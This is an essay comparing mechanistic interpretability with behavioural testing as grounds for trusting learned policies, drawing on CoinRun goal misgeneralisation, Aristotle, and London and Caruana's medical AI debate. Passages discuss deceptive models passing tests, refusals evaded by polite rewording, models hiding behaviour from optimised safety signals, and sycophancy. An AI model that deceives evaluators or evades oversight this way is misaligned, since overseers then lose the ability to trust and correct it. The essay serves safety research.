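# Should AI interpretability seek causal explanations or reliable behaviour?

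## Knowing that a policy works and knowing why

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why trained systems produce the outputs they do. These systems need explaining because training, rather than a programmer, produces the rules they follow. Engineers choose a network design, a set of examples or practice tasks, and a way of scoring the results. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to raise the score. The result is a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a game-playing program, the situation is the picture on the screen and the action is a button press. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is picking what comes next.

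A policy can work without anyone understanding its rule. An engineer can print every weight in the network and still not know which feature of a situation led the policy to choose one action. People call such a system a black box, though the name is slightly misleading because the contents are visible but hard to interpret. Wiblin, introducing an interview with the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, describes the contents of a frontier system as a jumble of tens of thousands of numbers.

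Some policies are easier to read than large neural networks because they are decision trees, which are branching series of if-then tests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, a method for training such policies. One policy learned to cross a small grid in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the tree was enough to see that the policy solved only that layout and had not learned the general task. The agent then got stuck in tests with the goal and lava in new places, which confirmed this.

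Someone who wants to rely on a network can study it from outside or from inside. Behavioural evaluation works from outside, judging a system by its outputs on chosen inputs. It usually produces a reliability figure, the rate at which the policy does what people want over a stated range of conditions. A 99% success rate means little without knowing which cases it covers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work from inside, explaining a behaviour by the computations in the network and then testing the explanation by intervening on those computations. They want a causal explanation, an account of which factors would change the behaviour if someone changed them, and how. People can learn that a policy works from a good evaluation and why it works from a good causal explanation. A small video game shows how different these two kinds of knowledge can be.

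### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test whether agents can cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward.

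In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on this game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The network's only input was the pixels on the screen. It received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, and it trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. By the end of training, the agent reached the coin competently.

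The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be at any reachable spot, without training it on them first. The agent still dodged enemies and got through the levels, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under a distribution shift (a difference between training and use conditions) but acts as if it had a different goal.

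"Goal" here is a summary of behaviour. Roughly, a policy counts as goal-directed if assuming that it maximises some reward predicts its path better than assuming that it follows an arbitrary rule. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition in a grid world. They computed a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and a probability below 0.07 for a path that wandered aimlessly. The definition therefore separates competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, though they concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

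The agent can still collect the coin without seeking it, because the coin often lies in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude baseline that only ever moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's rate alone does not show that it was seeking the coin. The gap of 3.63 points could come entirely from the agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the researchers watched individual runs, they saw the agent hopping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see the coin would have, so the coin may have attracted the agent slightly.

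### Two goals, one training record

On the training levels, "seek the coin" and "go to the end" fit everything the agent did equally well, and a little notation shows why more levels of the same sort would not have helped. Let R be a reward for getting the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the end. Where the coin always lies at the end, the two pay out together, so every policy earns the same under R as under R′. Now take an observer who starts with some odds between the two hypotheses and watches a record D of play on these levels. The rule for updating is

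new odds = old odds × P(D | seeks coin) / P(D | goes to end).

Both hypotheses predict the same play, so the fraction equals 1. The odds stay where they began, after one level or after 100,000.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call levels of this kind non-distinguishing, meaning that every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true one. Such levels never give a training signal against pursuing the stand-in. They also prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Training never finds the exact optimum, so a policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere still counts as a success if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar result for training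 environments in which two goals share all their optimal policies. A process that may return any capable agent that does well in such an environment may return one that goes wrong elsewhere.

These theorems establish what can happen, but in CoinRun the problem was easier to fix in practice. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues, using a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, found that one bit of human advice could supply the missing information. Their program used unrewarded play on 50 of the new levels to generate two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand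 end. After a human chose between two pictures, the retrained agent got the coin 71.70% of the time.

Each fix depended on somebody suspecting that the coin's position mattered, and there are always other possibilities to check. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going. They also examined the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, moving right and being near the wall respectively.

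When several goals fit the training record equally well, researchers attribute the one an agent learns to the biases of the network and the training algorithm, which are hard to guess in advance. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger study in simple mazes, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, with 108 agents in the first analysis and 276 pairings of objects. Their agents usually favoured shape over colour. A single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the pairings held back from the fitting, and preferences from a first round of training persisted through a second. The preferences seem to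 follow a pattern, but no success rate on the training levels would reveal it.

Researchers discovered that the CoinRun agent went for the end of the level through behavioural tests, without examining the network. They moved the coin in one test and made the wall permeable in another. Each test changed one factor and held the rest of the game fixed, so the results were evidence about causes. Well-chosen tests can therefore partly explain why an agent behaves as it does. These tests did so because somebody had already thought of the right alternative explanation.

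### The fact and the reason why

Aristotle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why. L'Erario (2019), in *Aristotle's Hylomorphic Conception of Knowledge*, gives his terms as *to hoti*, the fact, and *to dioti*, the reason why. The standard example comes from the *Posterior Analytics*, book I, chapter 13. The planets do not twinkle, and what does not twinkle is near, so the planets are near. This argument is valid, and Aristotle took its conclusion to be true, but it establishes only the fact, because the planets are not near *because* they do not twinkle. The explanation starts from their being near and concludes, since what is near does not twinkle, that they do not twinkle.

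Both arguments are possible because everything near fails to twinkle and vice versa, so a reasoner can start from either property. Aristotle adds that the property that isn't the cause may well be the more familiar one, which makes it the natural place to start. CoinRun's training levels had the same structure. The coin was always at the end of the level, so a policy could rely on either location equally well until someone separated them.

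The first chapter of Aristotle's *Metaphysics* contrasts two people. One has experience, and judges that a remedy helped Callias when he had a certain illness, and Socrates too, and many others. The other has the art of medicine, and judges that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that illness. Scholars disagree about what the first person lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* reports a traditional reading, on which he knows only a string of cases, and a newer one, on which he may know the full generalisation but not its cause. The newer reading fits a well-tested network better, since nobody doubts that such a network generalises. On either reading, Aristotle grants that the person with experience can get better results in practice than someone who has only the theory. One ancient school of physicians, the source of the word "empiricist", went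 further and rejected causal knowledge as both impossible and unnecessary (Salmieri, Bronstein and colleagues, 2013, *Episteme, demonstration, and explanation*).

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, book I, chapter 7, Aristotle himself warns against demanding the cause in all matters alike, since in some it is enough to establish the fact well. His example is first principles, where explanation has to stop somewhere. Defenders of opaque medical software have since applied the remark more broadly.

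In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there as well as a man who knows the road. Meno wonders why anyone should then prize knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were so lifelike that they ran away unless their owner tied them down. True opinions are useful for as long as people hold them, he says, but people do not hold them for long unless they work out why they are true.

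The CoinRun agent only partly fits this picture. Plato worries about a person losing an opinion while the road stays the same, but the agent's policy stayed the same and the coin moved. The agent does illustrate a narrower point, that success without an understanding of its cause gives no warning of when it will end.

Readers of Aristotle disagree about whether learning the cause of a fact also improves one's knowledge of the fact itself. On one view it does not, because an experimenter who has established that a phenomenon exists knows this as well as the theorist who later explains it, and the theorist may be relying on the experimenter's word. In the symposium by Salmieri and colleagues, Salmieri argues that Aristotle thought otherwise. On his reading, someone who learns that water is solid because it lacks heat comes to know the same fact more precisely, rather than adding a second fact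 to it. If the first view is right, explaining why a policy works adds no support to its measured reliability, so the explanation must be useful in some other way, for instance by helping people identify where the measurement stops applying.

### Whose knowledge, and of what

"Why did it do that?" can be a question about the world or about the policy. In a CoinRun training level, running right is the correct move because the coin is there, but the agent runs right for a different reason, as moving the coin showed. Similarly, when a person infers that the planets are near because they don't twinkle, the lack of twinkling explains the belief but not the distance. A complete account of a network that flags tumours in scans might name the image textures it uses without explaining the biology of the tumour. A pathology textbook would not identify those textures. Strictly speaking, interpretability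 research is about the policy. The two questions have the same answer only when the feature that drives the policy also makes its answer right, and much of the hope people place in explanation is that it would let them check for this.

A second confusion is about who has the knowledge. Aristotle's doctor both treats the patient and understands the treatment, but with a learned policy, one party can act while another understands why the action works. The designer of a thermostat knows why it switches the heating on, though the thermostat doesn't. A patient may know only that her surgeon's operations succeed, while the surgeon knows why. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, they learned more about why their agent ran right, but the agent itself did not change. So an argument that people should understand a system doesn't show that the system should understand its task, or vice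 versa. Philosophers have formal accounts of knowing why, and whether a policy needs to meet one is a separate question from whether its engineers do.

The main dispute is whether the people who build and rely on a learned policy need to know why it acts as it does, or only that it acts well over a stated range of conditions. One group wants causal explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, partly because outside behaviour can be consistent with more than one hypothesis. A second group holds that careful testing is enough to justify trust, and that requiring an explanation as well can reduce accuracy and delay useful systems. A third group uses whatever partial understanding of a model's internals helps with a concrete safety problem, and judges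 the work by measurable results on tasks that stand in for that problem. The best-known statement of this view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind.

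## The case for explaining how a policy works

Researchers who want causal explanations differ in how much they want to explain. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), hopes to understand networks completely, though he concedes that this may be impossible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes something closer to a medical scan in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The scan would be likely to find a wide range of faults in a model, including a tendency to deceive. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei bet strongly that a dependable scan would exist within five to ten years.

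The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people should study a complex trained network much as biologists study an organism, by working out what its parts do and how they act together. They contrast this with tools that answer one question about one decision. LIME, for example, estimates which features of an input counted most towards a classification. Other tools identify changes to the input that would have produced the decision a person wanted. Kästner and Crook think such tools are useful but say nobody can use them to predict what the system will do in a new setting.

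### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network, which in a language model only gives probabilities for what comes next. It leaves out whatever else is in the product people use, which may include a search tool, a second model or a procedure for choosing among answers.

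An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a counterexample in which a pen falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation puts the causes in the right order, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. Someone who says that a metal rod grew longer because all metals expand when heated cites a law but leaves out the mechanism. Heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. Correlations do not qualify either. Shark attacks may predict ice cream sales, but only because hot weather increases both.

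An explanation is falsifiable, in the usual philosophy of science sense, if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. For instance, the claim that a group of neurons detects curves fails if those neurons respond just as strongly to straight lines.

The CoinRun experiments do not meet this definition, because they showed which changes to a level altered the agent's path but not what the network computes between receiving the pixels and pressing a button. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the definition also has a limitation. People deal with whole systems rather than bare networks, and a complete account of a network may not explain what it does once it is connected to tools or other models.

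### When behaviour fits more than one hypothesis

The most common argument for looking inside a policy starts from the fact that two hypotheses about it can fit every test result equally well, as CoinRun illustrated. If the hypotheses imply different computations between input and output, examining those computations can distinguish them.

In CoinRun, the researchers could get around the problem by moving the coin. Amodei thinks deceit is harder to test for, because a model that does what people want and one that only pretends to will both try to pass the test. He compares relying on outward behaviour to detect deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but is unreliable.

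Gao compares the two approaches to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can add commands that print values and learn a little from each run. Or she can use a debugger, which lets her inspect the program as it runs and suddenly notice many wrong assumptions she did not know she was making. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to interpretability, because a debugger displays variables that a programmer chose and named, while nobody named the variables in a trained network.

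Kästner and Crook give the real example of CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Researchers found that CLIP would classify a picture of an apple as a phone if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. Kästner and Crook say that researchers could not have foreseen this through ordinary reliability testing. By examining the network, researchers found neurons that responded to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A tester could have found the mistake by writing a label and sticking it on an object, but would first have needed a reason to try it. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

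Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, support mechanistic research but think it has neglected much of what researchers can learn from behaviour. Researchers usually learn what a component does by changing it and watching the outputs, so mechanistic work already depends on behavioural evidence. Researchers can also design behavioural studies to look for the characteristic errors of a particular algorithm, which narrows down the possible mechanisms before anyone examines the network's internals. The argument from rival hypotheses therefore supports adding internal evidence without reducing behavioural testing.

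### Knowing when a safeguard will fail

Gao also argues that people who understand why a safeguard works are less likely to keep trusting it after it stops working. Every safeguard depends on conditions that a new model or a new use may remove. People who know those conditions can check whether they still hold instead of waiting for the safeguard to fail. Gao compares people who know only that a safeguard has worked so far to a computer user who toggles vaguely relevant settings until a broken program runs again.

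Suppose engineers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and it refuses every one in their test set. The refusals might depend on a few alarming words, and then a dangerous request that is worded politely will get through. Rewording should matter less if the refusals depend instead on something in the network that tracks what the answer would let a person do. Both mechanisms give the same refusal rate on the test set, so engineers must know which one the model uses before they can predict what kind of request might get through.

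Gao claims only that understanding makes an approach more likely to last "or at least warn you before it fails". Even the warning depends on how complete the explanation is. If the engineers' explanation leaves out something the refusals also depend on, the engineers may keep checking the wrong conditions.

Kästner and Crook see a similar need in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which says that whoever oversees a high-risk system should properly understand its capacities and limitations, so that they can notice anomalies and intervene. Kästner and Crook take this to require knowledge of how the trained system works inside. That seems too strong, because testing alone can reveal many of a system's limits, though it is less help with those nobody has thought to test for.

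### Repairing a fault at its source

Engineers usually correct a model by training it further on its outputs. This may remove the cause of a bad behaviour, or it may only teach the model to avoid that behaviour in situations like the training examples. If the fault has an identifiable cause inside the network, an engineer who finds that cause can change it directly, leave everything else alone, and then check whether the cause is gone. Amodei compares this to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and repeats the scan to follow the treatment.

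Anthropic researchers demonstrated a crude version of this kind of control. They identified a feature, a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept, for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. Changing one internal pattern can therefore alter behaviour predictably, though a fault such as dishonesty may not correspond to a single pattern.

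A reader who replied to Gao's essay gives another reason to want repairs of this kind. Many safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then train or select models to reduce the signal. This rewards a model for hiding the behaviour from whatever produces the signal, so the method becomes less useful the more strongly people optimise against the signal. The reader expects that someone who understood what was going wrong could correct the cause, and that this understanding might be harder for a model to evade.

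So far this is mostly a hope. Potts (2025) defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* but admits that he had no safety success story to cite. His example is the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and engineers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, mechanistic analysis did not contribute.

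### Knowledge that outlasts the model

Future systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, so a success rate measured on a current system is weak evidence about them. But networks that learn similar tasks may arrive at similar ways of doing them. If so, what researchers learn about one model's mechanisms will partly apply to its successors. Gao gives this as one of his two main reasons for seeking understanding. He expects that researchers would learn a lot about how to make GPT-2 interpretable if they had a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018.

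Kästner and Crook support the idea with a principle from Cao and Yamins, who work on explanation in neuroscience. The principle implies that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should tend to function in similar ways, roughly because a hard task has few efficient solutions. Developers have also been converging on similar network designs, which limits how different the learned mechanisms can be.

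This is the most speculative of the four arguments, because it depends on future systems that nobody can examine yet. It also understates the value of existing tests. The old results no longer apply to a new model, but an evaluator can rerun the tests in an afternoon. Mechanistic knowledge has a clear advantage only where the new model can do things the old tests did not cover.

### Whether networks contain explanations

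All four arguments assume that a network's internal structure is already an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Explanatory View Hypothesis.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast explaining a network with treating it as an oracle. Suppose an AI system recommends buying a certain stock. A user who treats it as an oracle can rely only on the record of its previous tips. On the explanatory view, she could also ask which features of the business led to the recommendation. They think this matters most when the system may have aims of its own, since a system that aimed to mislead her later would have good reason to build up a reliable record first.

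The hypothesis depends on a link between explanation and compression. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position can reproduce a long list of its later positions, and the equation is much shorter than the list. Similarly, a network that does well on new cases must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and an account of that regularity should be shorter than a list of everything the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this account the network's ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that each of its steps, and not only its final answer, matches what the network computes at the corresponding layer.

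An ur-explanation describes computations on representations, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a way to tell whether a pattern of activity represents anything. They borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, if a pattern represents the fact that a text is in French, someone should be able to tell from the pattern whether the text is French. Second, removing that information from the network should make it worse at tasks that depend on the language. Third, inserting the pattern while the network is processing English should make it more likely to treat the English as French. The third condition reflects the principle that nothing can represent the world unless it can also misrepresent it.

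To support the hypothesis, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument from philosophy. Successful scientific theories accurately predict things nobody has yet observed. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably close to it, and the unseen things they describe, such as electrons, probably exist. Trained networks also predict well on new cases, so their internal variables probably correspond to something real. By the same reasoning, a researcher's explanation of a network is probably close to what the network does if the explanation keeps correctly predicting the activity at every layer and the results of interventions.

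CoinRun shows the limits of this argument, because the agent's policy depended on a real regularity but not the one its designers intended. Success is evidence that a network has picked up some regularity, but weaker evidence that the network represents it as a compact rule that a person could write down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks may have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics, though they cite several cases in which researchers found genuine algorithms.

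If any account of the computation counted as an explanation, the hypothesis could never be false, because a record of every arithmetic step always exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi dismiss such records as neither concise nor illuminating. The claim worth testing is that a much shorter account exists, in terms of variables that the network actually uses. This would be false of a network that handled new cases well even though no shorter account of its computation was possible. It would also be false if the variables that researchers identified kept turning out to have no effect on the outputs. Failing to find a short explanation doesn't prove that none exists, so evidence against the hypothesis would have to build up from many failures across many networks.

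The hypothesis could be true and still be of no use to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility of "alien concepts", which matter to a network's computation but which no human could understand, however good the explanation. They call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they say researchers should consider working on something else if there is a convincing case against even the weak form. Kästner and Crook are less worried, because scientists have always had to invent concepts for unfamiliar things.

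### The objection from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for the online publication AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large networks are poorly suited to step-by-step explanation. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution.

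Their main argument is about size. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a reduction of more than a billion to one. If so short a summary captured the model, they argue, engineers could probably have built something far simpler instead. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A summary will tend to leave out these cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

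Kästner and Crook had already answered part of this by arguing that researchers do not have to explain a network one parameter at a time, because they look for patterns that involve many parameters and recur throughout it. Their example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers who studied it could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into lines and rough curves, which combine into curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following this description, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is good evidence that a short description can capture a large piece of a network. But the circuit performs one simple visual task and is tiny compared with a modern language model.

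The charge of reductionism also seems weaker on inspection. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists find mechanisms in cells, organs and whole animals, and that no one level is more mechanistic than the others. Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer researchers to work on representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Kästner and Crook count the same method as a form of mechanistic interpretability, so the two sides disagree partly about what to call it.

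The problem of unusual cases is harder to answer, because a short explanation can leave out the exceptions even when the system is easy to understand. Potts may well be right, in his reply to sceptics, that networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems designed by humans.

Another reply to Gao's essay makes a similar argument against the goal of full understanding. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a system, the commenter thinks it is out of reach, because the system has absorbed too much detail about the world for anyone to hold. Perhaps the person could study only the parts relevant to each question, but to be certain of her answer she would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter used to find it more promising to settle for good evidence instead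 of certainty, but has become less optimistic because of complications such as self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that researchers disable, making it look less important than it was. The commenter adds that someone who settles for good evidence might as well call the work pragmatic.

The commenter still wants much of this research to continue, partly because it may apply to very different future systems. The objection is strongest against attempts to show that a model is not deceptive. Researchers can find a deceptive mechanism by understanding only the part of the network that contains it, but to show that a model has no such mechanism, they need to know about every part where one could be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise say that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour may require a very precise one.

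### Measuring progress short of the goal

Gao accepts that nobody has a fully precise definition of full understanding, but argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it, just as developers have made rapid progress in AI without agreeing on a definition of general intelligence. In one of his measures, researchers test whether they have understood a feature by writing down when they think it becomes active, replacing its real activity with the activity their description predicts, and checking whether the model gets worse. In another, they test whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour by disrupting the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives.

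Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures that Gao and his colleagues can think of, so researchers have to use weaker measures and tighten them over time. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but he admits that it creates a bad incentive, because results on a stricter measure will look no more impressive than earlier ones. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

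Gao compares two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity as evidence of progress. One, from 2022, involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. A recent circuit from his team needed about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, his team found it in a new model they had trained to be easy to interpret, so the comparison is less direct. Gao guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models.

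Amodei also treats understanding as a matter of degree. By 2025, he reports, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts, and they still had to work out how the concepts interact.

Kästner and Crook accept that this work takes far more time and money than applying ready-made tools, and suggest that it may be justified only where the stakes are high. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk a model poses, he would rely in the near term on a massive amount of adversarial testing by large and varied teams. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects such tests to start failing as models move into more important and more adversarial settings.

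## The case for relying on tested behaviour

Potts would rely on testing until interpretability improves. Other writers defend testing as a lasting basis for trust. In their view, a good record under suitable conditions justifies using a policy even if nobody ever explains it. They have developed this position mostly for medicine, where doctors have long used treatments they do not understand.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two views of when a clinician may use an opaque system's output. The Validation View permits this if the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. The Explanation View also requires an explanation of why the system produced that output. This dispute is narrower than the one about whether researchers should study a network's mechanisms, because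 it concerns what a clinician needs before acting on a particular result.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for validation in 2019. He accepts that explanation is a good basis for trust in fields such as structural engineering. An engineer knows enough about causes to predict what loads a bridge will carry and what its materials will tolerate, and to say why one design is safer than another. She can therefore justify a decision by explaining it.

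London argues that medicine is different, because doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone learns why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, find similar examples in the literature, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy, but criticise London's conclusion.

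Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. Doctors relied on another false theory when they treated advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant. Researchers also tested vitamin supplements that they expected to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and a higher death rate than the control group.

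London concludes that trial results in medicine often have better support than the theories meant to explain them. When little is known about causes, requiring every system to be explainable puts weaker evidence above stronger evidence. In this context, he cites Aristotle's remark that it is sometimes enough to establish the fact.

London also doubts that explaining a network would give doctors the knowledge they want. One system associated a negative cocaine test in a patient's records with a higher chance of readmission to hospital. A doctor who knows this understands something about the system, but not how to keep the patient well, because nobody knows how the test result relates to whatever causes readmission. London worries that people who can read a model will mistake its associations for causes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018),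 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who opposes black boxes in high-stakes decisions, makes the same distinction between how a model works and how the world works.

A less accurate system makes extra errors, which means missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests for some people. London therefore thinks anyone who prefers a simpler model must show that patients gain something to make up for those errors. He calls it "a lethal prejudice" to have a blanket preference for simpler models without that evidence.

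London thinks a system needs more than accuracy to be fit for use. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has been tested for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to test the system on data from varied settings and look for the point at which its accuracy breaks down. Before hospitals adopt it, a trial should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits should continue afterwards.

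The history shows that an explanation can convince experts and still lead to bad results, which is a good reason to test treatments whatever the theory behind them. It is weaker evidence against relying on mechanistic explanations of networks. The surgeons relied on an untested theory of disease, but researchers can test an explanation of a network by intervening on the software as often as they like, without putting a patient at risk. London's conclusion is also compatible with much interpretability research, because he objects only to making explanation a condition of use.

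### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Under the plan described in *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), doctors would treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

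The warning came from another of the models, a rule-based system that people could read. It had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because people with asthma tended to seek care sooner and hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. The neural network could well have learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it to check. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home might have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

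Two different probabilities are involved:

P(death | asthma, usual care) and P(death | asthma, sent home).

The model estimated the risk under usual care because its data came from patients who had received that care. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the risk without it. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients and 10% of other patients die under usual care, but 20% of asthmatic patients would die if doctors sent them home. A model that ranks asthmatic patients as safer than the rest would match the records, but it would be dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because the same pattern would make its predictions look accurate.

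Caruana draws the lesson that people should use models they can read. In 2015, he and his colleagues published a study of the problem using a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor:

risk score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(chest pain) + …

Here b is a constant, and each f is a function that people can plot, inspect and edit. The new model showed that a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana says he believes the 1990s network had learned these patterns too, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based system had not produced rules about them. Correcting the network for asthma alone would have left the other errors in place. Caruana also reports that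 the newer models seem as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems. If so, hospitals would lose little by using them.

London, by contrast, argues that calling the model biased assumes it should measure how much danger patients would be in without current medical care. If its purpose is to predict who will die under standard practice, it is correct, and a hospital could use it to identify groups who need more care than they now receive. The records of all the other patients also reflect the treatment they received. London says that with fuller information about treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous for patients who do not get intensive care. He would let people use the model only for the kind of decision it has been tested on.

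The two agree on more than this suggests. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, also says that whether the model is correct depends on its use. The model would suit a health insurer but would need repair before doctors used it to choose treatments. The two differ over how people are likely to discover such a problem.

A careful person could have discovered the asthma pattern without reading any model, by asking how hospitals had treated the patients in the records. A clinical trial could have revealed it too, but perhaps only after asthmatic patients had died at home. Testers could also have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and watched the predicted risk fall. They could have tried every input like this because the list of named inputs was short. A scan or a page of text has no such list, so testers would have to guess which features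 to vary. The readable model helped because it showed the researchers a pattern they had not thought to look for.

### Computational reliabilism

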